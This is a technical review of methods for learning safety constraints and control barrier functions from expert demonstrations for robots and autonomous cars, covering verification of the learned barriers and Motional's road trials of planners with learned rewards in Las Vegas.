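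The same paper tests planning in four simulated mazes, with about 30,000 steps of expert data for each. Robots that planned with CF-KKT's map of the forbidden area spent 4% to 9% of their time inside that area, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, robots spent up to 6% of their time there, because the controller cut across corners. In the maze with a round obstacle, however, robots had no violations with the true map but spent 8% of their time in the forbidden area with CF-KKT's map, so errors in the learned map caused those violations.

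### A constraint for one vehicle

Suppose every demonstrator drives the car from the earlier examples, which brakes at 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, they all stay at least 33.3 m from the wall, the distance the car needs to stop. The demonstrations therefore fit the constraints "never touch the wall" and "never be too close to the wall to stop" equally well.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general. A policy that never fails must stay out of the unavoidable-failure set, and staying out is enough to prevent failure because the set includes the failure states. The two constraints therefore permit the same policies and have the same optimal ones, so safe demonstrations are not enough to distinguish them.

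A second theorem describes the constraint that an idealised learner finds when it marks a state as forbidden if an unconstrained policy visits it but an expert does not. If the unconstrained policy visits every state and the expert visits every state from which failure is avoidable, the marked states are exactly the unavoidable-failure set. Real experts do not visit every safe state, so a learner may also forbid safe states that are missing from the data.

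Qadri and colleagues simulated a car with a round obstacle in its way. They trained expert policies for an agile and a less agile version of the car, and collected about 200 demonstrations for each. The learned constraints resembled the sets of states from which failure is unavoidable, as computed by a numerical solver, and the less agile car's set was larger. The evidence consists of maps and classification scores rather than violation rates or rewards.

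A constraint learned on one vehicle can therefore be wrong for another. If the demonstrators drive a truck that brakes at only 3 m/s², the learned constraint forbids being within 66.7 m of the wall at 20 m/s. That constraint is safe for the car but needlessly strict, because the car can stop in half that distance.

Moving the constraint from the car to the truck is more dangerous. At 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, the truck satisfies the car's constraint but will hit the wall at 12.6 m/s even under full braking. A planner that looks far enough ahead with the truck's own dynamics would have braked earlier, but a safety filter that checks only whether the next state is forbidden would not. Qadri and colleagues consider only policies optimised over whole runs with the new dynamics, for which they find that transfer can cause excessive caution but not new failures.

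The same filter would work for the car, because the learned constraint already includes the car's stopping distance. Barrier functions rely on the same idea, and engineers can also train them from inferred constraints. A certificate for a learned constraint should name the vehicle and conditions it covers, because worn brakes or a wet road can have the same effect as switching to the truck.

Two methods might make constraints easier to transfer between vehicles. The first is to learn them from features that do not depend on the vehicle's dynamics. For the transfer to the point robot, Anwar and colleagues trained the constraint on position alone, so it could not include a speed-dependent stopping distance. The second is to learn constraints for several vehicles and forbid only the states that every constraint forbids. With only the truck and the car, the result is the car's constraint, which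 is still unsafe for the truck if a filter checks only the next state.

### Constraints that people can read

Scobee and Sastry's output is a list of forbidden states, actions and features, which an engineer can check much more easily than a neural network. A readable constraint can also be very accurate if the engineer already knows its form. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues specified that a robot's position must stay above a threshold and estimated the threshold from a single demonstration.

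| Robot | True limit | KKT estimate | ICSDICE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −3.00 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Ant | −3.00 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

Three of the four estimates are too strict, which is inconvenient but safe. The fourth, −3.99, would let the Ant go almost one unit into the forbidden area. An engineer who roughly knows the limit could spot this error immediately, but the same error inside a neural network might go unnoticed.

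When the form is unknown, a decision tree offers a compromise. It classifies a state with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the speed is above 15 m/s or the wall is closer than 33.3 m. These questions can describe a speed limit exactly, but they can only approximate a stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed. If a tree uses one minimum distance for all speeds from 15 to 20 m/s, that distance must be 33.3 m to be safe at 20 m/s, although a car at 15 m/s needs only 18.8 m. Dividing the speeds into bands of 1 m/s reduces the largest excess to about 3 m, but the tree needs 20 distances instead of four to cover speeds up to 20 m/s. A tree fitted for average accuracy could be worse, because its distances might be too short at the top of each band.

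Temporal logic can express rules about the order of events. In the notation used for model checking, ¬enter U stopped means that a car must not enter a junction until it has stopped. A list of forbidden positions cannot express this rule unless the state also records whether the car has stopped. A readable formula can still be wrong. If every demonstrator stopped because of cross traffic, the data would fit the stopping rule even if the true rule was only to give way.

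### Average violation rates and untested states

These experiments measure violations in different ways, and an average may not show how many episodes are unsafe. CF-KKT's best result was an average of 2.8 violating steps per 1,000-step episode. That could mean two or three violations in every episode, or violations at every step of about one episode in 360 and none in the rest. Hugessen and colleagues measure the share of episodes with any violation, which is closer to what is needed to certify a hard constraint.

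Even if one of the policies tested by Papadopoulos and Vouros had completed all 40 episodes without a violation, the evidence would be limited, because the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 7.5% on the failure rate.

The results also provide little evidence about the constraint in states that the policy never visits. Suppose a learned constraint covers the right edge of a road but not the left, and the task reward favours the right lane. The policy may complete every test safely because it never approaches the left edge. If someone then reuses the constraint with a reward for overtaking, the car could drive off the road.

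Comparing the learned constraint directly with the true one avoids this problem, but it requires knowing the true constraint. Zhang and colleagues, who knew it for their mazes, divided the area shared by the true and learned forbidden regions by the total area the two cover. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. This score does not distinguish missed hazards from excessive caution. A learned region scores 0.71 if it misses 29% of the true region and includes nothing outside it, but also if it covers the whole true region and is 41% too large.

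## Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

A barrier function shows that the vehicle can stay out of forbidden states, whereas a constraint only marks which states are forbidden. The function assigns each state a number h, and as long as the controller limits how fast h falls, the vehicle never leaves the region where h is zero or more. An engineer can therefore establish safety for runs of any length by checking a condition state by state. Researchers have learned barrier functions from expert demonstrations and combined them with inverse reinforcement learning, but they have mostly trained the function to meet the condition without proving that it does.

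### A limit on how fast h can fall

Let h be negative in every unsafe state. It is a barrier function if, in every state where h is zero or more, the vehicle has some action for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh, where κ is a positive constant. When h is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall further. When h is positive, it may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. With κ = 1 per second, h can lose at most 63% of its value each second, so it never becomes negative.

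For a car approaching a wall, the distance d is not a barrier function. If the car reaches the wall at 20 m/s, no action can keep d from falling below zero. Subtracting the stopping distance solves this problem:

h = d − v²/(2a)

The distance shrinks at rate v, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/a) × dv/dt

Under full braking, dv/dt is −a, the two terms cancel, and h stays constant, so h is the distance that would remain after a full stop. At a speed of 20 m/s and a braking deceleration of 6 m/s², h is +6.7 m when the wall is 40 m away and −3.3 m when it is 30 m away. The region where h is negative is exactly the unavoidable-failure set.

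The condition also determines how hard the car must brake. If the car brakes at b, h falls at a rate of v(1 − b/a). At 20 m/s, with κ = 1 and the wall 40 m away, this rate is 20(1 − b/6) and can be at most 6.7, so b must be at least 4 m/s². At the same speed, the condition requires no braking until the car is 53 m from the wall.

A safety filter can enforce this condition on any planner by replacing each action that violates it with the closest one that satisfies it. Because the condition does not involve the reward, the resulting certificate covers the planner and filter together but not the reward.

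The filter also has to act often enough. Suppose κ is 20 per second and h is 1 m. The condition then allows h to fall by 20 m per second, so the car may hold its speed of 20 m/s. If the filter acts only every 0.1 seconds, h is −1 m by the next check. A discrete-time version of the condition avoids this by requiring that h lose at most a fixed fraction of its value per step.

A barrier function is valid only for particular dynamics. On a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s sees the h above fall by 10 m every second even under full braking, so when h is near zero, no action meets the barrier condition.

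### Fitting a barrier to expert data

Few robots have a formula as simple as the one for braking. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, fit h to recorded states and actions instead. They assume that the engineer knows the dynamics and the basic safety requirement, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. Their method has three steps:

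1. Draw a ball of radius ε around each demonstrated state. The learned safe region has to lie inside the union of these balls.
2. Sample points from a thin layer around that union and label them unsafe, even though many of them may be safe.
3. Find the smallest function h, as measured by a norm, that is clearly positive at demonstrated states away from the layer and clearly negative at the sampled points. At every demonstrated state, h must also meet the rate condition with a margin γ when the vehicle takes the expert's action.

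The expert's actions matter because the condition requires only that some suitable action exists. Robey and colleagues point out that experts should therefore demonstrate how to move away from danger.

So far, the conditions hold only at a finite number of points. Extending them to the states in between requires a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. Let q(x) be dh/dt + α(h) under the action the expert took at the nearest demonstrated state x_i. The barrier condition is q(x) ≥ 0. If q changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

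q(x) ≥ q(x_i) − Lε ≥ γ − Lε

This is never negative if ε is at most γ/L. Similar bounds on h ensure that h is negative throughout the layer. The fitted function is therefore proven to satisfy the barrier conditions when the data are dense enough for its steepness and margins.

Robey and colleagues checked these conditions on a system with two state variables. The radius was 0.0167 and the margin 0.01, so q could change by at most 0.6 per unit of distance. They report that every condition held. However, the proof has a small gap because they measured the slope only at the data points, and the proof requires the steepest slope anywhere within ε of each point.

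The certified region was also small. The safety requirement allowed every state whose two coordinates were at most 1, but the learned region was a ring with inner radius 0.23 and outer radius 0.40, around the circles the expert had traced. The method excluded the centre of the ring, which was safe, because the expert had not gone there.

Dense data become harder to obtain as the number of state variables grows. If the region is 100 times as wide as ε, covering it takes on the order of 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six. Demonstrations help by limiting the region to places where an expert would go.

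The paper's other example has six state variables, the positions and headings of two aircraft. One dataset came from 400 random starts with an automatic controller that already used a known barrier. The other came from people steering both aircraft in a browser. Robey and colleagues trained a neural network with two layers of 64 neurons to learn a barrier from each dataset, and both barriers kept the aircraft apart in tests from every starting position tried. They did not verify the theorem's conditions for this example. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is intractable in general, and the only general method they knew for bounding the Lipschitz constant of its gradient was sampling.

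### Errors in the model and the sensors

The proof above assumes that the dynamics and state are known exactly. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey et al., 2021) allows for errors in both, provided the engineer can bound them. The method subtracts the largest effect these errors could have on the rate condition and requires the result to be at least zero.

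For the braking car at 20 m/s, h rises by v/a, or 3.3 m, for each 1 m/s of speed that the car loses. If the real car may decelerate by 0.5 m/s² less than the model, h could fall by 1.7 m per second even under full braking, so the original h is no longer valid. Replacing 6 with 5.5 m/s² in the formula makes h valid again and increases the required distance from 33.3 m to 36.4 m. Sensor error requires a further margin, equal to the largest possible error times a Lipschitz bound on the rate condition.

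Lindemann and colleagues tested their method in CARLA, a driving simulator. The barrier controlled only the steering, and the expert was an automatic controller that knew the exact state. The method labelled the outermost 40% of the recorded states as unsafe. With exact state information, the car had one collision on a course outside the training data. A valid barrier would have prevented the collision if the run had begun inside the learned safe region, so either the run began outside that region or one of the theorem's conditions failed.

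In another version, an image network estimated the car's sideways position from a dashboard camera. The researchers set the bound on its error to 0.1. The theorem requires this bound to hold for every image the camera could produce. Good accuracy on the training images does not establish that it does.

The theorem is proved, but the barriers learned in CARLA are not shown to satisfy its conditions. Training a neural network turns those conditions into penalties, so the trained network may still violate them. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying every condition may be impossible in practice.

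### A barrier beside the learned reward

In *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022) add a barrier to adversarial IRL, which trains a reward to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and a policy to score well on that reward. They first train a network h to be positive in demonstrated states and negative in 1,024 program-generated states close to obstacles. They then train the policy on the learned reward plus a penalty for breaking the rate condition.

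They tested this on a simulated racing car and drone among moving obstacles, with 100 runs in each setting.

| Setting | Collisions, plain IRL | Collisions, with barrier | Success, plain IRL | Success, with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 8 obstacles | 0.58 | 0.49 | 97% | 95% |
| Car, 16 obstacles | 1.00 | 0.80 | 63% | 64% |
| Drone, 32 obstacles | 0.61 | 0.31 | 34% | 30% |

The paper calls the collision figures a ratio over the 100 runs, but they probably count collisions per run, because a share of runs could not average 1.00 with the reported standard deviation of 0.12. The drone's improvement is also uncertain, because the standard deviation without the barrier was 0.40.

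Training encouraged the barrier condition to hold but did not guarantee it. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to the balance between safety and reaching the goal. The barrier leaves the learned reward unchanged, so another planner using only that reward would lose whatever protection the barrier gives.

### A barrier trained on an inferred constraint

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) infers labels for dangerous states that nobody can specify by hand. The method needs the dynamics, safe demonstrations, and a reference controller that does the task but ignores safety. It trains a constraint network to recognise states that the controller visits and the experts avoid. It then runs the controller from random starts, labels the resulting states with the constraint network, and trains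 a barrier on those labels. An ideal constraint learner would find the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, which is exactly the set the barrier has to exclude.

The table compares this method with a barrier trained on the true labels and with Lindemann and colleagues' method. Each cell gives the percentage of runs with a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal.

| Task | Inferred labels | True labels | Lindemann and colleagues |
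|---|---|---|---|
| Robot passing an obstacle | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 | 0.0 / 9.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0.0 |

The method backed by a theorem performed worst on the last two tasks. The theorem guarantees safety only if the learned function meets its conditions. The method learned that function from 100 demonstrations for the car and 60 for the quadrotor, and it had to infer the unsafe states from the edge of the data.

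When the quadrotor's barrier was trained on inferred labels, most collisions came from errors in those labels, since training on the true labels reduced the collision rate to 1.5%. A shortcut that Yang and Sibai used to speed up training contributed to the problem, and without it the collision rate was 9.3%. Even with true labels, collisions occurred on three of the four tasks, because the barrier was only trained to meet the condition. Yang and Sibai state that training neural barriers this way sacrifices guarantees of correctness.

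### Rewards that have the form of a barrier

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, build the barrier into the reward itself. Ordinary adversarial IRL can assign any reward to a move from state s to state s′. Their method allows only rewards of the form

q(s, s′) = h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s))

This is the discrete-time barrier condition, so a move satisfies it when its reward is at least zero. Training raises q on the expert's moves and h in the expert's states, and lowers them on the robot's own moves and states. A further penalty on steep changes in q makes the barrier smoother. The method needs only the states the expert visited, not the actions or any safety labels.

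The researchers added this restriction to GAIL, which trains a policy, and to MPAIL, which plans ahead with a model. In simulation, the robot navigated a maze with a wall that was absent during training. On a small real car, they ran 20 trials of each method across four obstacle arrangements.

| Method | Collision rate, simulation | Collisions, real car | Goals reached, real car |
|---|---|---|---|
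| GAIL | 20.5% | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier reward | 0% | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 12.3% | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier reward | 0% | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The improvement on the real car is large, especially for MPAIL, which also reached the goal far more often. In simulation, the barrier lowered MPAIL's average task reward from 0.455 to 0.338. Twenty trials without a collision give a 95% upper limit of about 14% on the collision rate, and this limit applies only to arrangements like the four tested.

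Here too, the method trains for the barrier condition but does not prove that it holds. Training treats all of the robot's own behaviour as unsafe, which becomes less accurate as the robot improves. In the training maze, the discriminator's output, which the paper defines as q, stayed between −0.5 and 0, so the robot's moves were at best at the boundary of the condition q ≥ 0.

Even with a perfect h, this reward would not enforce the condition, because a planner maximises the total reward over a run. With α(h) = κh, the discounted total of q is a positive multiple of the discounted total of h, plus a constant that depends only on the starting state. With γ = 0.9, a run where h is 1, then −1, then 5 scores higher than one where h stays at 1, even though the state with h = −1 is unsafe. To turn such a reward into a hard constraint, an engineer would have to add a filter that requires q ≥ 0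 at every step, and prove that some action always meets this requirement.

### Searching a whole region for a violation

Proving that a trained network is a valid barrier means checking infinitely many states. A constraint solver does this by searching for a counterexample, which is a state with h ≥ 0 that is unsafe or where no action meets the rate condition. If the solver shows that none exists, the barrier is valid for the modelled dynamics.

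Many of these methods use networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a fixed set of active neurons, the network is a linear function, so the state space splits into pieces with a different linear function on each. A network with 48 neurons has up to 2^48, or about 280 trillion, patterns of active neurons, although many may never occur.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, reduce the work by checking only the pieces that contain part of the boundary h = 0, which a vehicle must cross to leave the safe region. Their algorithm finds one such piece, moves to its neighbours along the boundary, and repeats until it has covered them all. On each piece, a solver checks that h does not fall at the boundary under the vehicle's fixed controller. This test is exact, so it can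 also prove that a barrier is wrong, whereas more cautious tests can only fail to confirm it.

The braking example shows why an approximate barrier needs such a check. Suppose a network replaces the curve v²/(2a) with a straight line between 18 and 22 m/s. The line is never more than 33 cm from the curve, and it errs on the side of caution. Its slope is 3.33 m for each 1 m/s, so under full braking at 6 m/s²

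dh/dt = −v + 3.33 × 6 = 20 − v

At 21 m/s, h falls by 1 m per second even under full braking. If h is zero at that moment, the car leaves the region that the barrier is supposed to protect. It can still stop before the wall, but this h is not a valid certificate because its slope is inaccurate here, even though its values are accurate.

### Bound propagation

A faster alternative is to calculate bounds on the rate condition over a small region. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) compute upper and lower bounds on h and its gradient by propagating bounds through the network layer by layer. They combine these with bounds on the dynamics to get a lower bound on the rate condition. If this lower bound is at least zero, the condition holds throughout the region. Otherwise, the algorithm divides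 the region and repeats the calculation on each part.

The type of bound strongly affects how tight the result is. For the exact braking formula under full braking, dh/dt is −v + v. If v is between 18 and 22 m/s, bounding the two terms separately puts dh/dt between −4 and +4, which is too wide to determine its sign. Bounds that are linear functions of v keep track of how both terms depend on v, so the terms cancel and the total is exactly zero.

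This method works with many activation functions, not just ReLU, and a GPU can check many regions at once. The method also doesn't need a separate Lipschitz bound, which Robey and colleagues could not compute for their aircraft network. Vertovec and colleagues verified larger networks than the leading solver-based methods could. However, the bounds are conservative, so a valid barrier may fail the test until the regions are small enough.

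### Aircraft collision avoidance and the limits of verification

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory used constraint solvers to verify networks that steer aircraft away from each other. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier design in which a verified fallback controller took over whenever a collision was imminent. The researchers recognised that the two controllers could interfere with each other and keep the aircraft from reaching its goal, so they began verifying the network directly.

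They considered guarantees over all possible inputs too difficult in general, so they trained small ReLU networks, translated them into constraints for a solver, and reduced the set of inputs the solver had to check. They finally demonstrated the approach on a network trained by reinforcement learning to avoid collisions. Like any certificate for a policy, such a proof no longer holds once the network is retrained, whereas a verified barrier in a filter remains valid as long as the dynamics stay the same.

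Network size and the number of state variables are still the main limits on verification. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) leaves deeper networks and higher-dimensional systems to future work. *SEEV* (2024) trains the barrier to have fewer linear pieces along its boundary, which makes it easier to verify, but describes higher-dimensional systems as challenging. It also calls exact verification of networks without ReLU neurons an open problem.

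Robey and colleagues' aircraft barrier illustrates both limits. Its 128 neurons use a smooth function instead of ReLU, so the exact methods do not apply. Bound propagation can handle such neurons, but dividing each of the six state variables into 100 intervals would give a trillion regions. Adaptive splitting would need fewer regions, and a better choice of variables could reduce the number even more. With just three inputs, describing one aircraft's position and heading relative to the other, the same division would give a million regions.

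## Road trials of planners with learned rewards

The self-driving car company Motional has tested two planners with learned rewards in Las Vegas traffic, keeping a safety driver ready to take over. When the car relied on the learned reward alone, the driver had to intervene about every mile and a half. With a rule-based filter or a tree search, the driver intervened several times less often. However, the trials covered only a few hundred miles, far too few to show that a planner respects a hard constraint.

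### Generate, filter and score

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the earlier planner, DriveIRL. It makes each plan in three stages:

1. A hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 paths along the route. Each has a constant acceleration, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², and all of them return to the centre of the lane.
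2. A rule-based filter removes the paths that it classes as unsafe.
3. A neural network scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

The network is the learned reward. Its inputs are six features of each path: the time to a collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the speed limit, sideways acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and how smoothly the path continues the car's recent motion. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained it with maximum-entropy IRL on about 556 hours of expert driving. Training compares each path only with the other generated paths, so in effect it teaches the network to pick the expert's choice from a short list.

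The short list also limits the harm that errors in the reward can do. DriveIRL can choose only among ordinary ways of following a lane, while a planner that searched every possible path might find a bizarre one that the network wrongly scores highly. But the reward cannot ban collisions by itself. The network squeezes each feature's score into the range from −1 to 1 before weighting and adding the scores, so a path that ends in a crash loses only a limited number of points, and the training does not guarantee that this loss outweighs the scores for other features.

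### What the filter checks

The filter checks each path assuming that the car follows it for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², with a limit on how abruptly the braking builds up, and that other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s². The path passes if the car would always stay at least 1.5 m behind the vehicle ahead. The car should then always have a safe way to stop, which keeps it out of the unavoidable-failure set as long as the assumptions hold. This use of a simple check to supervise a complex planner is a recognised architecture called run-time assurance.

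Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s and the path keeps the car at that speed. The leader stops within 14.3 m. The car covers 10 m in the first second and another 23.5 m while braking, so the path passes only if the gap is at least 33.5 − 14.3 + 1.5 = 20.7 m.

The rule leaves several situations uncovered:

- The leader may brake harder than 3.5 m/s², or stop dead in a collision. At 6 m/s², it stops from 10 m/s in 8.3 m, and the car then has to brake harder than the filter assumed.
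- A vehicle may cut in from the next lane. The filter expects it to brake in its own lane, and once it is in front, the gap may be too short for any path to pass.
- Crossing traffic may not brake. Assuming that it does is cautious for a leader but can be optimistic for a vehicle on a side road, which may drive into the car's path instead of stopping short of it.
- The car may run a red light, because the rule concerns only the distance to other road users.
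- The sensors may miss a vehicle or misjudge its position.

Motional's patent application for the filter, *Safety Filter for Machine Learning Planners* (Tomov, Wolff and Omari, 2023), reveals two more gaps. In one example, which uses the same braking figures, the filter looks six seconds ahead and checks the path at only 12 moments. At 15 m/s, the speed limit on the Las Vegas Strip, the assumed stop takes 7.4 seconds. After six seconds the car is still moving at 3.4 m/s and needs another 2.3 m to stop, but the rule guarantees only 1.5 m. Slightly harder braking would prevent a crash, so this gap weakens the guarantee more than it makes a crash likely. The example also allows the filter to ignore every vehicle except the one directly ahead.

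### Collisions in simulation

Phan-Minh and colleagues tested the planner on 3,000 recorded scenes. The planner controlled the car for ten seconds while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. The collision rate was 0.003 (about nine scenes) without the filter and 0.001 (about three) with it. The filter also cut the tailgating rate from 0.017 to 0.006, but slightly reduced comfort and progress. A standard hand-written car-following formula had a collision rate of 0.005.

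These figures count only collisions with a vehicle in front, because replayed vehicles cannot react and often hit a car that drives more slowly than the recorded expert did. The 3,000 scenes total 8.3 hours of driving, so even the filtered planner collided about once every three hours.

Further tests on 1,000 scenes show how much the reward's safety depends on choices made before training.

| Change to the training | Collision rate | Tailgating rate |
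|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Keep possibly unsafe paths as targets | 0.036 | 0.049 |
| Use the expert's exact path as the target | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| Remove the time to collision | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Remove the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead | 0.004 | 0.035 |

Training targets can be unsafe even when the expert drives safely, because the expert's exact path is not on the short list and training normally treats the closest generated path as the demonstration. If the expert stopped half a metre behind another car, a path that stops a metre further on is very close to the expert's but ends in a collision. Phan-Minh and colleagues avoid this by discarding possibly unsafe paths before they pick the closest one.

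Removing the time-to-collision feature had the largest effect, which confirms that a learned reward needs features that describe the hazard. Small differences in the table mean little because a rate of 0.001 corresponds to a single scene.

### The first miles on the Strip

After simulations and closed-course tests, Phan-Minh and colleagues ran DriveIRL on the busy Las Vegas Strip. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The operator took over twice for undesired behaviour, and otherwise only where the test required it, such as at construction zones and bus stops. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the test required it.

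By the rule of three, driving 6.9 miles without a failure excludes only failure rates above about one per 2.3 miles. A video clip from the tests also shows that the safety driver had to take over when the planner failed to handle a sharp cut-in.

### Tree search in place of a fixed list

DriveIRL's generator proposes nearly the same accelerations in every situation. In many scenes most of them are unsuitable, and the filter sometimes rejects all the useful ones. *TreeIRL* describes a successor that replaces the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go.

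Every half second over an eight-second plan, the car can choose one of five values of jerk. This gives 5^16, or about 150 billion, possible sequences. The search explores a small part of them by repeating four steps 400 times:

1. Start from the present and move down the tree of choices, preferring those that have scored well so far or that the search has rarely tried.
2. On reaching an untried choice, add it to the tree.
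3. Estimate its value by simulating the rest of the eight seconds with the car-following formula.
4. Update the scores of all the choices that led to it.

The planner then takes 100 sequences from the most-visited branches and completes them with the same formula. It uses a learned reward, trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving, to pick the most human-like sequence. The search takes about 10 milliseconds on a laptop, fast enough for a car that must replan ten times a second.

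TreeIRL uses two rewards because its search needs a separate one. The search reward is hand-written and penalises jerk, short gaps, collisions and departures from the speed limit. The collision penalty is finite and grows with the square of the relative speed. In the published formula, a gap of almost zero is penalised by about 40 units before scaling, while contact at a relative speed of 1 m/s is penalised by only 10. The search discourages collisions but does not remove them from the list the way a filter would.

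The planner also relies on a single prediction of what other vehicles will do, which does not account for their reactions to the car. It controls only speed along a lane, so the results below do not cover lane changes.

### Simulated cut-ins and real miles

All four planners (both versions of DriveIRL, the tree search alone, and TreeIRL) had a collision rate of 0.01 on 7,051 recorded scenes. The researchers therefore looked separately at 134 scenes in which another vehicle cut in abruptly at short range. They also ran 717 difficult scenes in a more realistic simulator and tested the four planners on public roads.

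| Planner | Collision rate, cut-ins | Collision rate, realistic simulator | Miles per safety takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 0.34 | 0.05 | 1.43 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.16 | 0.03 | 6.76 |
| Tree search alone | 0.31 | 0.04 | 7.68 |
| TreeIRL | 0.19 | 0.03 | 17.89 |

The filtered planner collided in about 21 of the 134 difficult cut-ins and TreeIRL in about 25, a difference too small to rank them. These counts include only collisions that the car could have avoided by slowing down, so even the two safest planners had an avoidable collision in roughly one cut-in out of six.

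On the road, the number of takeovers follows from the mileage and the published rates.

| Planner | Miles | Safety takeovers | Following | Traffic lights | Cut-ins | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 45 | 25 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 87.9 | 13 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |

The first row comes closest to a road test of a learned reward by itself. The safety driver had to prevent a collision with the vehicle ahead about every 2.6 miles.

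The two versions of DriveIRL differ only in the filter, which reduced failures in the situations its rule covers. With the filter, car-following failures fell from 25 in 64 miles to one in 88, and cut-in failures fell from 12 to two. More than half of the remaining takeovers involved traffic lights, which the rule does not cover.

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) added a safety filter to a planner that imitates human drivers, and drove the combination in San Francisco. Among other things, the filter checks for red lights, stop signs, right of way and the edge of the road, and it replaces a failed plan with the most similar one that passes. In simulation, it reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, or one every 217 miles, but the car fell well behind the recorded driver about 30% more often.

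### How much the mileage can support

In 2022, the filtered DriveIRL drove 6.9 miles with no takeovers for undesired behaviour, but in the later trial it had 13 safety takeovers in 87.9 miles. The two results are compatible, because if the true rate is the later trial's one takeover per 6.76 miles, a car has a 36% chance of completing 6.9 miles without one. The later trial also included routes away from the Strip.

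*TreeIRL* describes its planner as about two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL. This is true of following failures, but the improvement across all safety takeovers is about 12-fold. TreeIRL had no following failures in 268.4 miles, while DriveIRL had one every 2.57 miles.

Zero failures in 268.4 miles rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one per 89 miles. That is enough to show a large improvement over DriveIRL, but a car that mishandled one cut-in per 100 miles on average could still have produced the same record. Miles are also a poor unit here, because a mile without a cut-in provides no evidence about how the car handles them.

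The 15 safety takeovers of all kinds give a 95% range of one per 11 miles to one per 32 miles. Even one takeover per 32 miles is far too many to satisfy a hard constraint.

The trial suggests that the learned reward contributed to safety. TreeIRL had fewer than half as many takeovers per mile as the tree search alone, even though both use the same search. If the two were equally safe, chance would produce a gap this large in TreeIRL's favour only about 2% of the time. Part of the gap may still come from smoother braking, which can reassure a safety driver without preventing any collisions.

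### The same planner in a different car

A planner's output has to pass through other software before it moves the car. Both versions of DriveIRL used Lab2Car, a program that turns a rough path into constraints and computes a trajectory the car can physically follow. TreeIRL and the tree search used a program that only smooths the path. The road trials therefore compared whole systems, and some of the difference between DriveIRL and TreeIRL may come from these programs.

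The researchers chose these pairings after trying both programs with both planners. In simulation, the choice of program made little difference to the tree search. On the road, the car tapped its brakes sharply every 0.6 miles with Lab2Car and every 1.5 miles with the smoother.

They suspect that delay is the cause. The tree search runs faster than Lab2Car and plans as if the car had already carried out its earlier commands. While Lab2Car is still processing a request for gentle braking, the search makes several more plans, each with harder braking than the last. By the time Lab2Car catches up, the latest plan calls for a sudden hard brake. A certificate for the planner running with one program would not cover the planner running with the other.

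Lab2Car can also keep the car clear of other vehicles, but the researchers did not use that feature in this trial. Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024, *Lab2Car*) tested it in simulation with a planner trained by imitation, and front collisions fell from an average of 0.063 per scene to 0.008. They note that such constraints cannot reduce collisions to zero, because they depend on predictions of what others will do, which may be wrong. DriveIRL's filter has the same limitation.

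### Why the road and the simulator disagree

DriveIRL had less than twice TreeIRL's collision rate in the realistic simulator, but more than 12 times as many safety takeovers per mile on the road. It braked and accelerated more smoothly than TreeIRL in simulation, but the test team recorded more discomfort with DriveIRL on the road.

Takeovers explain part of both differences. A safety driver may intervene when a collision merely looks likely, and the sudden braking during a takeover makes the ride less comfortable. Another weakness is that the simulated traffic follows its recorded course whatever the car does.

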